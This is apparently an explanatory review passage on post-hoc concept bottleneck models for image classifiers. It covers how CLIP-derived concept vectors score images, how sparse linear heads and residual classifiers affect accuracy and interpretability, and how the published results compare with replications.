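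To check the alignment with CLIP, Tan and colleagues removed from each class's weight vector the part that pointed along the text vector for the class's name. Accuracy fell for about 174 of the 200 species. This is reasonable evidence that the name vectors point in relevant directions, but removing "Sooty Albatross" also changed the accuracy for other species, so the directions are not specific to one bird. The test also used only species names, so it provides little evidence about phrases like "blue iris".

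The freedom to choose concepts also has a drawback, because many different sets of weights can reproduce the same v_c when there are more concepts than coordinates in the embedding. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible combinations is unlimited. The set of weights a user sees is therefore not the only possible explanation of the class.

### Specialist concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for fine-grained or specialist concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil in skin lesions. They used concept vectors made from words only for everyday images, not for skin lesions. Captions on the internet rarely describe lesions in a dermatologist's terms, so CLIP's text encoder has had little chance to learn what a blue-whitish veil looks like.

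Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the warning still holds for general versions of CLIP. On skin lesions, the plain prompt was 25 points less accurate than the linear probe, compared with a gap of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. Both classifiers use the same image embeddings, so much of the information needed for a diagnosis is present in them, but the text vectors don't align with it. Written descriptions helped a lot with satellite photographs but made no real difference on skin lesions. The gap was even larger for identifying aircraft models, at 32 points, so the weakness extends to fine distinctions outside medicine.

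These figures are for diagnoses, and a visual pattern such as a veil might be easier or harder to describe in words. For everyday concepts too, *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that CLIP often scores images without a concept higher than images that contain it.

A text encoder trained on medical images and their descriptions might do better. Yuksekgonul and colleagues considered the biomedical models of their time less competitive because they had smaller training sets, but hoped they would improve. We can't tell from the results for general CLIP whether newer medical models have overcome the problem. One could test this directly on Derm7pt, where experts have already labelled the lesions for blue-whitish veils. The test would score held-out lesions along a medical model's text vector for "blue-whitish veil" and along a CAV learned from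 labelled lesions in the same model, then compare how well each separates lesions with and without a veil.

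## How is an image scored, by linear projection or by cosine?

Once the concept bank is ready, a post-hoc bottleneck has to turn each embedding into one number per concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the formula

score_i(x) = f(x) · c_i / ‖c_i‖²

where ‖c_i‖ is the length of the concept vector. This projection score is the multiple of c_i that comes closest to the embedding. It is negative if the embedding points away from the concept.

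Two other common formulas start from the same dot product. One is the signed distance from the embedding to the SVM's boundary:

distance_i(x) = (f(x) · c_i + b_i) / ‖c_i‖

Here b_i is the SVM's intercept, which a PCBM discards. The *torch_concepts.nn.CAVEmbeddingToConcept* component of the PyTorch Concepts library computes this distance for concept vectors fitted by logistic regression, so a positive score always means that the fitted classifier predicts the concept.

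The other formula is cosine similarity, which has no intercept and divides by both lengths:

cosine_i(x) = f(x) · c_i / (‖f(x)‖ ‖c_i‖)

### A worked example

For example, if an embedding is f = (3, 4) and the concept vectors are c_1 = (2, 0) and c_2 = (1, 1), their lengths are 5, 2 and about 1.41, and the dot products of f with c_1 and c_2 are 6 and 7. The table gives all three scores for f and for an embedding twice as long, with the intercepts set to zero.

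| Formula | c_1, f = (3, 4) | c_2, f = (3, 4) | c_1, f = (6, 8) | c_2, f = (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection score | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Distance | 3 | 4.95 | 6 | 9.90 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

Only the cosines stay the same when the embedding doubles in length.

The projection score also depends on the length of the concept vector. If c_2 were (3, 3) instead of (1, 1), its direction, distance and cosine would not change, but its projection score would fall from 3.5 to 1.17. That is below the 1.5 for c_1, even though f points almost exactly along c_2. Projection scores therefore can't show which concept is strongest in an image unless the concept vectors have equal lengths.

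The length of a concept vector from an SVM depends partly on how far apart the concept's positive and negative examples are. The SVM leaves a gap 1/‖c_i‖ wide on each side of its boundary, so examples that are far apart give a short vector and large projection scores. The length also depends on C, a setting that controls how heavily the SVM penalises examples on the wrong side. The example commands in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' released code use five values of C, from 0.001 to 10. Two concept banks fitted to the same images with different values of C can give projection scores on different scales.

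Software sometimes uses a different formula from the one in the paper it implements, but three tests can show which formula a program computes. Doubling an embedding changes the projection score and the distance but not the cosine. For an embedding of zeros, the projection score is 0, the distance is b_i/‖c_i‖, and the cosine is undefined. Doubling both c_i and b_i halves the projection score but doesn't change the distance.

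### When the choice matters

If every embedding and concept vector has length 1, all three formulas reduce to the dot product, apart from any intercept. Text concept vectors have no intercept, so the three formulas give the same score when CLIP embeddings and text vectors are both scaled to length 1.

In other cases, a linear head can often compensate for the difference. Suppose the concept c_1 should add 3 to a class's total for f = (3, 4). The head can multiply the projection score of 1.5 by 2, or the distance of 3 by 1. An SVM intercept adds the same amount to a concept's score for every image, and the head can cancel this with its own intercept. Without a penalty on the weights, the projection score and the distance therefore allow the same predictions.

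A PCBM's head is trained with an elastic net penalty, which penalizes larger weights more. This puts concepts with long vectors at a disadvantage under projection scoring, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. Two concepts that are equally useful for the task may therefore get different weights only because one vector is longer. Scaling every concept vector to length 1 before training removes this effect.

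The head can't make up for cosines in the same way, because embedding length differs from image to image. Suppose a head chooses class A when the score for c_1 is above 2, and class B otherwise. With projection, the embedding (3, 4) scores 1.5 and goes to class B, while (6, 8) scores 3 and goes to class A. With cosines, both score 0.6, so no head can separate them.

Cosine ignores an embedding's length, and whether that loses useful information depends on what the length represents. The usual ResNet embedding averages over all positions in the image, so a dog that fills the frame can produce a longer embedding than a small dog on a blank background. Ignoring that difference helps if the task is to name the animal, but hurts if its size in the frame matters. CLIP was trained to compare images with texts by cosine, so cosine is the natural choice for its embeddings.

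### Overlapping concepts and true projection

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their scoring step as a projection onto the subspace spanned by the concept vectors, which contains every weighted sum of them. But their formula projects the embedding onto each concept vector separately. These projections add up to the projection onto the subspace only if the concept vectors are at right angles to one another.

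In the example, c_1 and c_2 are 45 degrees apart. The projection of f onto the line through c_1 is 1.5 c_1 = (3, 0), and its projection onto the line through c_2 is 3.5 c_2 = (3.5, 3.5). The sum of the two is (6.5, 3.5), which is far from f = (3, 4), because it counts the direction they share twice. To write f exactly as a sum, one has to solve

a_1 (2, 0) + a_2 (1, 1) = (3, 4).

The second coordinate gives a_2 = 4, and the first then gives a_1 = −0.5. So c_1 has a positive score but a negative coefficient.

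The score measures how far f points along c_1, considering c_1 alone, while the coefficient is the amount of c_1 needed once c_2 is in the sum. Four copies of c_2 go too far to the right, and subtracting half a copy of c_1 corrects this. If c_1 stood for "striped", a coefficient of −0.5 would therefore not mean that the image lacks stripes.

For a whole bank, the coefficients are

a = (CCᵀ)⁻¹ C f(x),

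where the matrix CCᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of concept vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, only their squared lengths remain in this matrix, and each coefficient equals the projection score. The inverse exists only if no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others. If one is, different sets of coefficients give the same sum, and the data can't determine which set is right.

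When the inverse exists, an unpenalised linear head can make the same predictions from the scores as from the coefficients, but with different weights. In the example,

a_1 = 2 × score_1 − score_2 = 3 − 3.5 = −0.5.

Suppose a class depends only on the coefficient of c_1. A head that uses scores then needs a weight of 2 on c_1 and a weight of −1 on c_2. A user might take the −1 to mean that the second concept counts against the class, but it only corrects for the overlap. Overlap also makes the effects of edits harder to predict, because setting one weight to zero leaves the other without the weight that offset it.

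Scoring concepts one at a time doesn't necessarily lose information, however. From the projection scores 1.5 and 3.5, anyone who knows the two concept vectors can work out that f = (3, 4). Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the embeddings lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, a classifier can rebuild them exactly from m or more linear scores along random directions. Cosines would give only the embedding's direction, since they discard its length.

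### The gap between CLIP's images and texts

CLIP embeds images and text in separate regions of a shared space. Even a photograph and its own caption usually have a cosine similarity well below 1.

CLIP's training objective allows this because it depends only on differences between cosines. For each image, the model has to pick the matching text from the batch, and adding the same amount to every cosine would not change the probability it gives each text. Small differences are enough because CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At that cap, a cosine lead of 0.05 over another text makes the matching text about 150 times as probable.

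A simplified model shows how the gap compresses the scores. Suppose every image embedding is 0.8u + 0.6g, where u is a direction common to all images and g is a unit vector that depends on the image. Every text vector is 0.8v + 0.6s, where v is common to all texts and s depends on the concept. If u and v are at right angles to each other and to every g and s, the cosine between an image and a text is

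0.6 × 0.6 × (g · s) = 0.36 (g · s).

If g · s varies from −0.2 to 0.6, the cosines vary only from −0.07 to 0.22. A perfect match between g and s would give just 0.36, so a cosine of 0.2 can indicate a strong match, though readers can't tell this from the cosine alone.

The baseline can also differ between concepts. If one text vector points slightly towards u, its cosine with every image is higher. This can bias a comparison of the "snow" and "fur" cosines of a single photograph, but not a comparison of different photographs by their "snow" cosines.

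Centring subtracts each concept's average score over the training images, so a score of zero means average for those images. A linear head can offset this shift by adjusting its intercept, so centring alone makes the scores easier to read without changing what the head can predict.

Standardising also divides each centred score by its standard deviation across images. If the standard deviation is 0.02, a head needs a weight of 50 for a one-standard-deviation rise in the score to change a class's total by 1. After standardising, it needs a weight of 1. When training includes a penalty on the weights, this difference can determine whether the head uses the concept at all.

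Standardising can also amplify noise. If none of the training images show stripes, the "stripes" score still varies slightly for other reasons, and standardising gives this variation the same spread as the scores for a concept that appears in some images and not others. Standardising also makes the scores relative to the training set. If the training images are all ski photographs, a standardised "snow" score of zero means a typical amount of snow for a ski photograph.

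Centring the embeddings themselves has a different effect. The user subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text vector from every concept vector, then rescales each result to length 1. In the simplified model, if g and s average to zero, this removes u and v and restores the full range of −0.2 to 0.6. This kind of centring can change the predictions, because the rescaling differs from image to image.

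### Scoring all the concepts together

Joint sparse decomposition scores concepts jointly rather than separately. It approximates the image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concepts and uses the weights as the scores. SpLiCE (2024) introduced this approach for CLIP. It first centres the image and text embeddings to reduce the gap between them, then expresses each image embedding as a sparse sum of text embeddings from a large vocabulary of common words.

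SpLiCE also requires the coefficients to be zero or positive, so no image contains a negative amount of a concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) calls the set of all sums of concept vectors with such coefficients a concept cone. In the worked example, the cone covers every direction between c_1 and c_2, from 0 to 45 degrees. The embedding f points at 53 degrees, just outside the cone, so the best non-negative fit is 3.5 c_2 with no c_1.

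Rocchi and colleagues count post-hoc bottlenecks among the methods that define such a cone. They assume that concept scores can't be negative, but a PCBM's plain projection scores can be.

PCBM-ReD, the method that Gong and colleagues published in January 2026, turns joint decomposition into a complete concept bottleneck. It has four steps.

1. Find candidate concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions in a large dictionary, finds the recurring directions, and a multimodal language model describes the top images for each. Another language model condenses the descriptions into short phrases, rates them, and drops those that are not visible, don't help to distinguish the classes, or describe only the background.
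2. Select a bank. Starting from an empty bank, an algorithm repeatedly adds the phrase whose text vector most reduces the error in rebuilding a sample of image embeddings. It skips any phrase whose vector is a weighted sum of those already chosen.
3. Decompose each image. The method writes the embedding as a sum of at most n text vectors plus a remainder, and discards the remainder.
4. Train the head. A linear classifier learns to predict the class from the rebuilt embedding.

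The method uses the autoencoder's directions only to find the phrases. The final concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so the problems with wording and ambiguous names remain.

Gong and colleagues suggest orthogonal matching pursuit for the third step. It picks the concept vector most closely aligned with the embedding, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. After each choice, it recalculates the coefficients of all the concepts chosen so far. For f = (3, 4), it first picks c_2 with a coefficient of 3.5, which leaves a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5). If n is 1, it stops and c_1 gets a score of 0. If n is 2, it adds c_1 and recalculates the coefficients of c_1 and c_2 as −0.5 and 4. A concept's score therefore depends on the image, n, and the other concepts in the bank.

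The selection step reduces overlap but doesn't eliminate it. The vectors c_1 and c_2 are only 45 degrees apart, yet both would pass the test because neither is a multiple of the other. Close synonyms also pass, although the algorithm is unlikely to add a second one if it barely reduces the error.

In a PCBM, the penalty makes the head sparse, so each class depends on few concepts. PCBM-ReD makes the scores sparse instead, so each image has few active concepts. If W_k is the weight vector for class k, the rebuilt embedding gives that class a total of

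a_1 (W_k · c_1) + … + a_m (W_k · c_m)

plus an intercept. Each term is the contribution of one concept, and most terms are zero because most coefficients are. This gives a short explanation of a single prediction, but a user who wants to know how the model recognises melanoma in general may have to read a weight for every concept in the bank.

The rebuilt embeddings keep nearly all the information that CLIP's own classification needs. Before any training, Gong and colleagues used the text vectors of the class names as the head's weights. Across 11 image datasets, rebuilding the embeddings changed average accuracy by 0.04 points and accuracy on any one dataset by at most 0.3 points.

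After training on labelled images, PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy, 0.4 points below the linear probe. It was 0.6 points more accurate than the probe on ImageNet and 1.8 points less accurate on skin lesions. Gong and colleagues think general language models may lack the terminology to describe skin tumours precisely.

They also compared it with other bottlenecks, using the same smaller CLIP model as Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent. Label-free CBM, a different method, trains a layer to match CLIP's similarity scores.

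| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.80 | 70.10 | 72.14 |
| PCBM | 84.50 | 56.00 | 63.63 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.40 | 65.13 | 62.40 |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.61 | 70.03 | 72.01 |

PCBM-ReD is nearly as accurate as the linear probe, even on CIFAR-100, where the PCBM trails the probe by 14 points. The two methods use different concepts as well as different scores, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from decomposition. In a separate comparison, Gong and colleagues replaced the coefficients with CLIP's similarity scores, and average accuracy on these three collections was clearly lower.

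The reason for that difference is less clear. If the concepts are linearly independent and an image can use any number of them, a linear head could make the same predictions from the similarity scores as from the decomposition. The scores may be harder to learn from because they vary little and overlap, so a head needs large weights that partly cancel. PCBM-ReD's head also starts from the class-name vectors, which a head on similarity scores might not do. Repeating the comparison with standardised similarity scores and a fully trained head would show whether decomposition itself improves accuracy.

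Average accuracy on the same three collections levelled off at about 300 concepts, though 50 gave reasonable results. Choosing concepts by how well they rebuild the embeddings worked better than choosing them at random or by clustering, especially for small concept banks.

The researchers also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations on whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the prediction. PCBM-ReD got higher ratings than both a version without phrase filtering and one whose concepts came from a language model that had not seen the images. The volunteers did not compare decomposition with similarity scores, so their ratings mainly support the choice of phrases.

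Some published explanations contain phrases that fit the class badly. For a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, a long-haired dog, the top three concepts include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". For a purple coneflower, they include "red and yellow flowers". The decomposition selects phrases whose vectors help rebuild the embedding, and a vector can do that even if its phrase doesn't describe the image correctly.

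## How does the head classify, and how much accuracy is lost?

The head of a PCBM has one weight for every pair of concept and class. With m concepts and an intercept b_k, the total for class k is

total_k = w_k1 score_1 + … + w_km score_m + b_k

The head predicts the class with the largest total. Yuksekgonul and colleagues allow other readable classifiers, such as decision trees, but used linear heads in their experiments.

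### The training objective

Training looks for the weights that minimise

average of −log p(correct class) + (λ / mK) × sum of (α|w| + (1 − α)w²)

where K is the number of classes and the sum runs over all mK weights.

The first part is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities, with p_k proportional to e raised to total_k. If a lesion's total for "malignant" is 1 higher than its total for "benign", the head gives malignancy a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the lesion is malignant and 1.31 if it is benign, and it grows as the head becomes more confident in the wrong class.

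The second part is the elastic net, a penalty that mixes the absolute size of each weight with its square. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the mixing parameter α to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty is on absolute size, which makes the head sparse. The penalty on w² becomes negligible as a weight approaches zero, so on its own it shrinks weights without removing them. The penalty on |w| falls at the same rate all the way to zero, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless its concept reduces the loss by more than the weight adds to the penalty.

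The small squared part of the penalty is meant to spread weight across similar concepts, but at α = 0.99 it has little effect. Suppose two concepts have identical scores and their weights for a class must sum to 1. The penalty is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 if one concept gets all the weight, and 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995 if the two share it equally. Because the difference is so small, a slight advantage in one concept's scores can determine which of the two appears in the explanation.

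Dividing by mK turns the sum into an average, so a larger concept bank doesn't automatically increase the penalty. The strength λ still has to be chosen for each task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned it on part of the training data, using 2.0 for HAM10000 and 0.001 for ISIC, the two skin-lesion datasets. Their appendix gives both 2.0 and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, so a reader can't tell how sparse that head was meant to be.

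On their code page, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a trade-off between the penalty and how interpretable the head is, and suggest watching the concept weights while adjusting λ and α. This is practical advice, but a user who keeps adjusting until the weights look sensible can no longer treat sensible weights as evidence that the model works as it should.

### How to read the weights

Researchers usually inspect a head by listing the concepts with the largest weights for a class. For malignant skin lesions in HAM10000, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the top concepts were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks. For benign lesions, they were typical pigment networks, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. For the class "rose" in CIFAR-100, the top concepts were "flower", "thorns" and "red".

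The signs of all six concept weights in the skin-lesion classifier match what dermatologists look for. Random signs would all match only one time in 64. But the match is weaker evidence that each vector represents the concept it is named after. Lesions with irregular streaks are more often malignant, so a vector learned from them could represent "looks malignant" in general and still get a positive weight.

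To explain a single prediction, a user multiplies each concept's weight by the image's score for that concept. If "blue-whitish veil" has a weight of 0.8 and a lesion scores 1.5, the concept adds 1.2 to the total for malignancy. A concept with a large weight adds nothing if the image's score for it is zero, so the top concepts for a class can differ from the top concepts for one of its images.

Weights also have to be compared across classes. Under softmax, only differences between class totals matter, so adding 0.5 to the "red" weight of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. A positive "red" weight for roses therefore favours them only over classes with a smaller "red" weight. The interpretation is slightly different for the heads in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' code, which were fitted with scikit-learn's SGDClassifier. With more than two classes, it trains a separate yes-or-no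 classifier for each one, so a weight is evidence for its class against all the others together.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues add that the weights may not reflect the causal effect of a concept, since concepts interact. A weight measures the effect of changing one score while the others stay fixed. Adding thorns to a photograph would probably change the scores for "flower" and "plant" as well.

### The published accuracy figures

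The table gives the results that Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2023 for concept vectors learned from labelled images. The results are averages over ten runs, except those for the original models.

| Task | Backbone | Metric | Original | PCBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
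| COCO-Stuff | CLIP ResNet-50 | Mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Birds (CUB) | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | Inception trained on HAM10000 | AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | Inception trained on HAM10000 | AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Mean average precision measures how well the model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, averaged here over 20 objects. For the skin tasks, AUROC measures how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, and random guessing gives 0.5.

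Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that the PCBM is comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. This is reasonable for COCO-Stuff, the bird dataset and HAM10000, where its score drops by less than 0.03, but less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the error rate doubles from 11% to 22%.

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" also reports that the PCBM matches the original model on both skin-lesion datasets with only eight concepts, but its table shows an AUROC gap of 0.085 on ISIC. The original model ranks about 18% of malignant–benign pairs wrongly, and the PCBM about 26%. The penalty is unlikely to have caused the gap, because λ was 2,000 times smaller than on HAM10000, with the same number of concepts and classes. The eight concepts probably leave out something that the linear probe uses.

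The backbone's training may also explain the gap between the two skin tasks. The Inception network was trained to separate benign from malignant lesions in HAM10000, so its embeddings for those images should already be spread out along one strong benign-to-malignant direction, which eight concept vectors can easily capture together. For ISIC, the same backbone and concepts had to transfer to images from a different collection, where the useful information is probably spread over more directions.

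Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the 170 Broden concepts aren't expressive enough to separate the fine classes in CIFAR-100. A set of 170 would be large enough if it contained the right concepts, because a linear classifier for 100 classes depends only on differences between class totals and so needs at most 99 directions. But concepts such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness" don't do much to separate a maple from an oak.

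The results for text concept vectors support this explanation. The table compares the two kinds of concept bank on the tasks where Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried both.

| Task | Original | PCBM, labelled images | PCBM, text | PCBM-h, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.769 |

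Text vectors closed roughly half of the gap on each task. The text banks for CIFAR-100 and COCO-Stuff were much larger than Broden's 170 concepts, so size may have helped there. But the CIFAR-10 bank had only 206 concepts, and accuracy still rose by 5.6 points, which suggests that choosing concepts for the task matters more than size. Some of the gain may come from near-synonyms of the class names.

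These figures are mostly outdated, because PCBM-ReD has since come within 0.1 percentage points of the linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same version of CLIP. A small loss of accuracy would not show that the concepts are right, though, because enough random vectors can also preserve the embedding, as Schmalwasser and colleagues prove.

### Comparison with a fully annotated bottleneck

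Only the bird dataset has the concept labels needed to train an original concept bottleneck model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one on it with the same 112 concepts, the same frozen ResNet-18 and a linear final layer. Its accuracy was 0.629, compared with 0.588 for the PCBM, 0.610 for PCBM-h and 0.612 for the backbone's own classifier.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the annotated bottleneck with different numbers of labels and report that it needed about 20 times as many as the PCBM to match its accuracy. At 100 images per concept, the PCBM used 11,200 labels, which would fully annotate only 100 images for the annotated bottleneck. Twenty times as many would be 224,000 labels, or 2,000 fully annotated bird images.

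The factor of 20 depends on how many labeled images the PCBM used per concept. The example command for the bird dataset on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' code page specifies 100 samples per concept instead of 50. If that means 100 positive and 100 negative images, the PCBM used twice as many labels and the factor falls to about 10.

The annotated bottleneck may also have done worse partly because it had fewer species labels. The PCBM's head learned from the species labels of the whole training set. If the annotated bottleneck was trained only on its annotated images, 100 images would have covered at most 100 of the 200 species, and the model couldn't have classified the others.

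The bird labels also take unusually little work to write down, since they are the same for every photograph of a species. An ornithologist could fill in the whole table with 200 × 112 = 22,400 entries, only twice as many labels as the PCBM uses. In a task such as classifying skin lesions, where concepts differ between images of the same class, this shortcut isn't available and the PCBM's advantage should be larger.

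Annotated bottlenecks can score higher than 0.629 on these birds. The comparison kept the backbone frozen, whereas the original design trains it along with the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.683 for a retrained bottleneck with a ResNet-18 and 0.708 with an Inception network, both after 100 passes through the training data. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, got 0.801 with another Inception network. Training details differ between these studies, so not all of the improvement comes from unfreezing the backbone. Still, someone who has the concept labels and can train a network has little reason to choose a PCBM for its accuracy.

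### How PCBM-h recovers accuracy

To fit the residual classifier r, which is linear like the head, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the head as before and freeze it. They then minimise

cross-entropy of (head(scores) + r(f(x)))

plus a small penalty on the squared weights of r. The model adds the two totals for each class before applying softmax.

Fitting the head first lets the concepts explain as much as they can. If both parts were trained at once, the residual classifier r could learn patterns that the head was able to explain. When r is trained second, it can reduce the loss most on images that the head gets wrong. With cross-entropy, an image's gradient on the total score for its correct class is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model currently gives that class. When training of r begins, an image with p = 0.3 therefore contributes a gradient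 14 times as large as one with p = 0.95.

The head is frozen, so its weights are the same in PCBM and PCBM-h. A user can remove the residual classifier at any time to recover the plain PCBM.

PCBM-h came within 0.002 of the original model on COCO-Stuff, the birds and HAM10000, and within about 0.02 on the other tasks. Its ISIC score of 0.801 has a reported standard error of 0.056. If that is a standard error over ten runs, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.18, which is very large for an AUROC. The standard error may be a misprint, but as published, the score is too uncertain to show that PCBM-h recovers the loss on ISIC.

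Some algebra shows why a good recovery is to be expected. Let W be the matrix of the head's weights and S the matrix that turns an embedding into concept scores, with rows c_i / ‖c_i‖². Let R be the weights of the residual classifier. Apart from the intercepts, the class totals are

W S f(x) + R f(x) = (W S + R) f(x).

PCBM-h is a single linear classifier on the embedding. Setting the residual weights to R = V − W S makes it identical to any other linear classifier with weights V. PCBM-h can therefore represent the linear probe exactly, whatever concepts the bank contains, so where it is less accurate than the probe, as on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the cause must be the penalty or the length of training.

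### Can the residual classifier take over the decision?

The main objection to PCBM-h follows from the same algebra. Whatever W is, adding R can produce any linear classifier, so the displayed weights place almost no limit on how the model classifies images. In the extreme case R = V − W S, the residual classifier cancels the head and replaces it with V, while the user still sees "blue-whitish veil" at the top of the list. Only the penalty on R discourages this.

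In a less extreme case, the concept scores might put a lesion's total for malignancy 1.0 above its total for benignity, and the residual classifier might lower the difference by 1.5. The model would then predict "benign", even though the concepts that the doctor can inspect together favor "malignant".

Knab and colleagues define a concept bottleneck as a model that predicts only from its concepts, and PCBM-h doesn't meet that definition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call it a less interpretable but more powerful variant. They acknowledge that a concept's net effect may differ from its displayed weight, and that the residual classifier, R, may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. R also weakens edits to the head, since it can retain information about a pruned concept.

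Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured how often the residual classifier changes the PCBM's predictions by comparing PCBM and PCBM-h on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the 170 Broden concepts. They grouped images by the PCBM's confidence, the probability it gave to its predicted class. When confidence was high, the two models nearly always agreed and the PCBM was usually right. PCBM-h mostly changed low-confidence predictions, which were often wrong. It also changed the confidence less when it was already high.

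"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" goes further in places and says that PCBM-h changed predictions only to fix mistakes. The accuracy figures imply that it corrected at least 42% of the PCBM's errors on CIFAR-10 and at least a third on CIFAR-100. A linear correction of that size would probably spoil some correct predictions among thousands of images, so it seems safer to say that the changes mostly fixed mistakes.

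Even in the weaker result, the agreement is consistent with a residual classifier that makes nearly all the decisions, as well as with one that fills small gaps. Two classifiers trained on the same labels tend to agree on easy images and disagree on hard ones, even if they have nothing else in common. A linear probe that used no concepts would probably show the same pattern of agreement with the PCBM.

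The confidence result is no more decisive, because softmax compresses large differences between class scores. Suppose there are two classes and the residual classifier always adds 3 to the predicted class's lead. For an image where the head's lead is 0, confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.95. For a second image where the head's lead is 5, confidence rises only from 0.993 to 0.9997. The residual classifier contributes equally in both cases, but a plot of confidence would show almost no change for the second image.

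A more direct test would compare what the head and the residual classifier each contribute to the class scores before softmax. For each image, a user can subtract the runner-up's score from the predicted class's score and split the difference into the part from the head and the part from the residual classifier. If the residual part is usually larger, the concepts explain little even when both models make the same prediction. Testing the residual classifier alone would also help. If it were nearly as accurate as the two combined, the head would be close to redundant.

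It is also possible to correct the displayed weights. Moving an embedding by one concept vector c_i raises that concept's score by 1. If the concept vectors are at right angles, this changes a class's total by

w_i + r · c_i

where r is the class's row of R. If "blue-whitish veil" has a displayed weight of 0.8 and r · c_i is −0.6, the net weight is only 0.2. When concept vectors overlap, the other scores change too, and their weights have to be included. Either way, the calculation needs no images and would give users a more accurate list than the head's weights alone.

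To limit the residual classifier, Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest borrowing a penalty from PIE, a method for tabular data that combines the effects of individual features with more complicated interactions. A simple alternative would be to subtract each embedding's projection onto the concept subspace before passing the embedding to the residual classifier. That would make r · c_i zero for every concept, so the residual classifier couldn't cancel a concept weight directly. It could still respond to veils through other features that tend to occur with them, and it could still outweigh the head. It could also no longer correct mistakes the head makes within the concept subspace, which might reduce accuracy somewhat.

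Sawada and Nakamura instead limited the number of unnamed concepts in their model. They trained an annotated bottleneck for the birds with 112 named concepts and a fixed number of unnamed ones, which the network learned without annotations. The error rate was 19.9% with no unnamed concepts, 18.3% with 16 and 17.7% with 144, so the first 16 gave most of the improvement. A user can examine each unnamed concept separately, and Sawada and Nakamura mapped which parts of an image activated it. But even a single unnamed concept can decide between two species if its weight is large. Their model also computes new concept weights for every image, so it has no fixed list of weights to read.

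### What the 2024 replication found

Midavaine and colleagues tested three claims about PCBMs. They generally reproduced the claims that a PCBM preserves the original model's performance and that it needs no labelled concept dataset, but they did not reproduce the claim about editing.

The replication's code, published as *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps the original programs for learning concept vectors from Broden, the bird dataset and Derm7pt, and runs the experiments with the settings that Yuksekgonul and colleagues specified. Midavaine and colleagues had to fill in some missing code and details. Their success is good evidence that the published accuracy figures weren't accidents or transcription errors. It is weaker evidence about how an independently built PCBM would perform, because the replication shared so much code with the original.

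The claim that performance is preserved was already generous for the original results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ISIC. Replicating those results wouldn't strengthen the claim, because similar numbers would mean similar accuracy gaps.

The new experiments with sound are a harder test because nobody had chosen the method's settings for them. Midavaine and colleagues used AudioCLIP with two collections of recordings, UrbanSound8K (ten classes of city noise) and ESC-50 (50 classes of everyday sounds). They took text concepts from both collections and from the AudioSet ontology, a hierarchy of names for sounds. The table gives accuracy.

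| Model | UrbanSound8K | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.613 | 0.670 |
| PCBM, text concepts | 0.558 | 0.280 |
| PCBM-h, text concepts | 0.603 | 0.280 |
| PCBM, labelled concepts | 0.411 | 0.400 |
| PCBM-h, labelled concepts | 0.462 | 0.410 |

On UrbanSound8K, the results with text concepts resemble those for images. The PCBM loses 5.5 points of accuracy, PCBM-h recovers most of that loss, and text concepts work much better than labelled ones.

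On ESC-50, the PCBM with text concepts loses 39 points and does worse than the PCBM with labelled concepts. Midavaine and colleagues conclude that the extension to sound supports the main claim, but these results don't. The concept bank can't be the whole explanation, because adding the residual classifier made no difference with text concepts and gained only one point with labelled ones. If the original model is a linear classifier on the same embeddings, PCBM-h could have matched it with the right weights. The problem would then lie in the fitting, perhaps because ESC-50 has only 40 recordings per class or because the settings chosen for images don't suit it. Fitting an ordinary linear probe to the same embeddings with the same optimiser and penalty would test this. If the probe also stayed near 0.28, we could conclude little about concept bottlenecks from the low score.

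## Does high accuracy show that the concepts are right?

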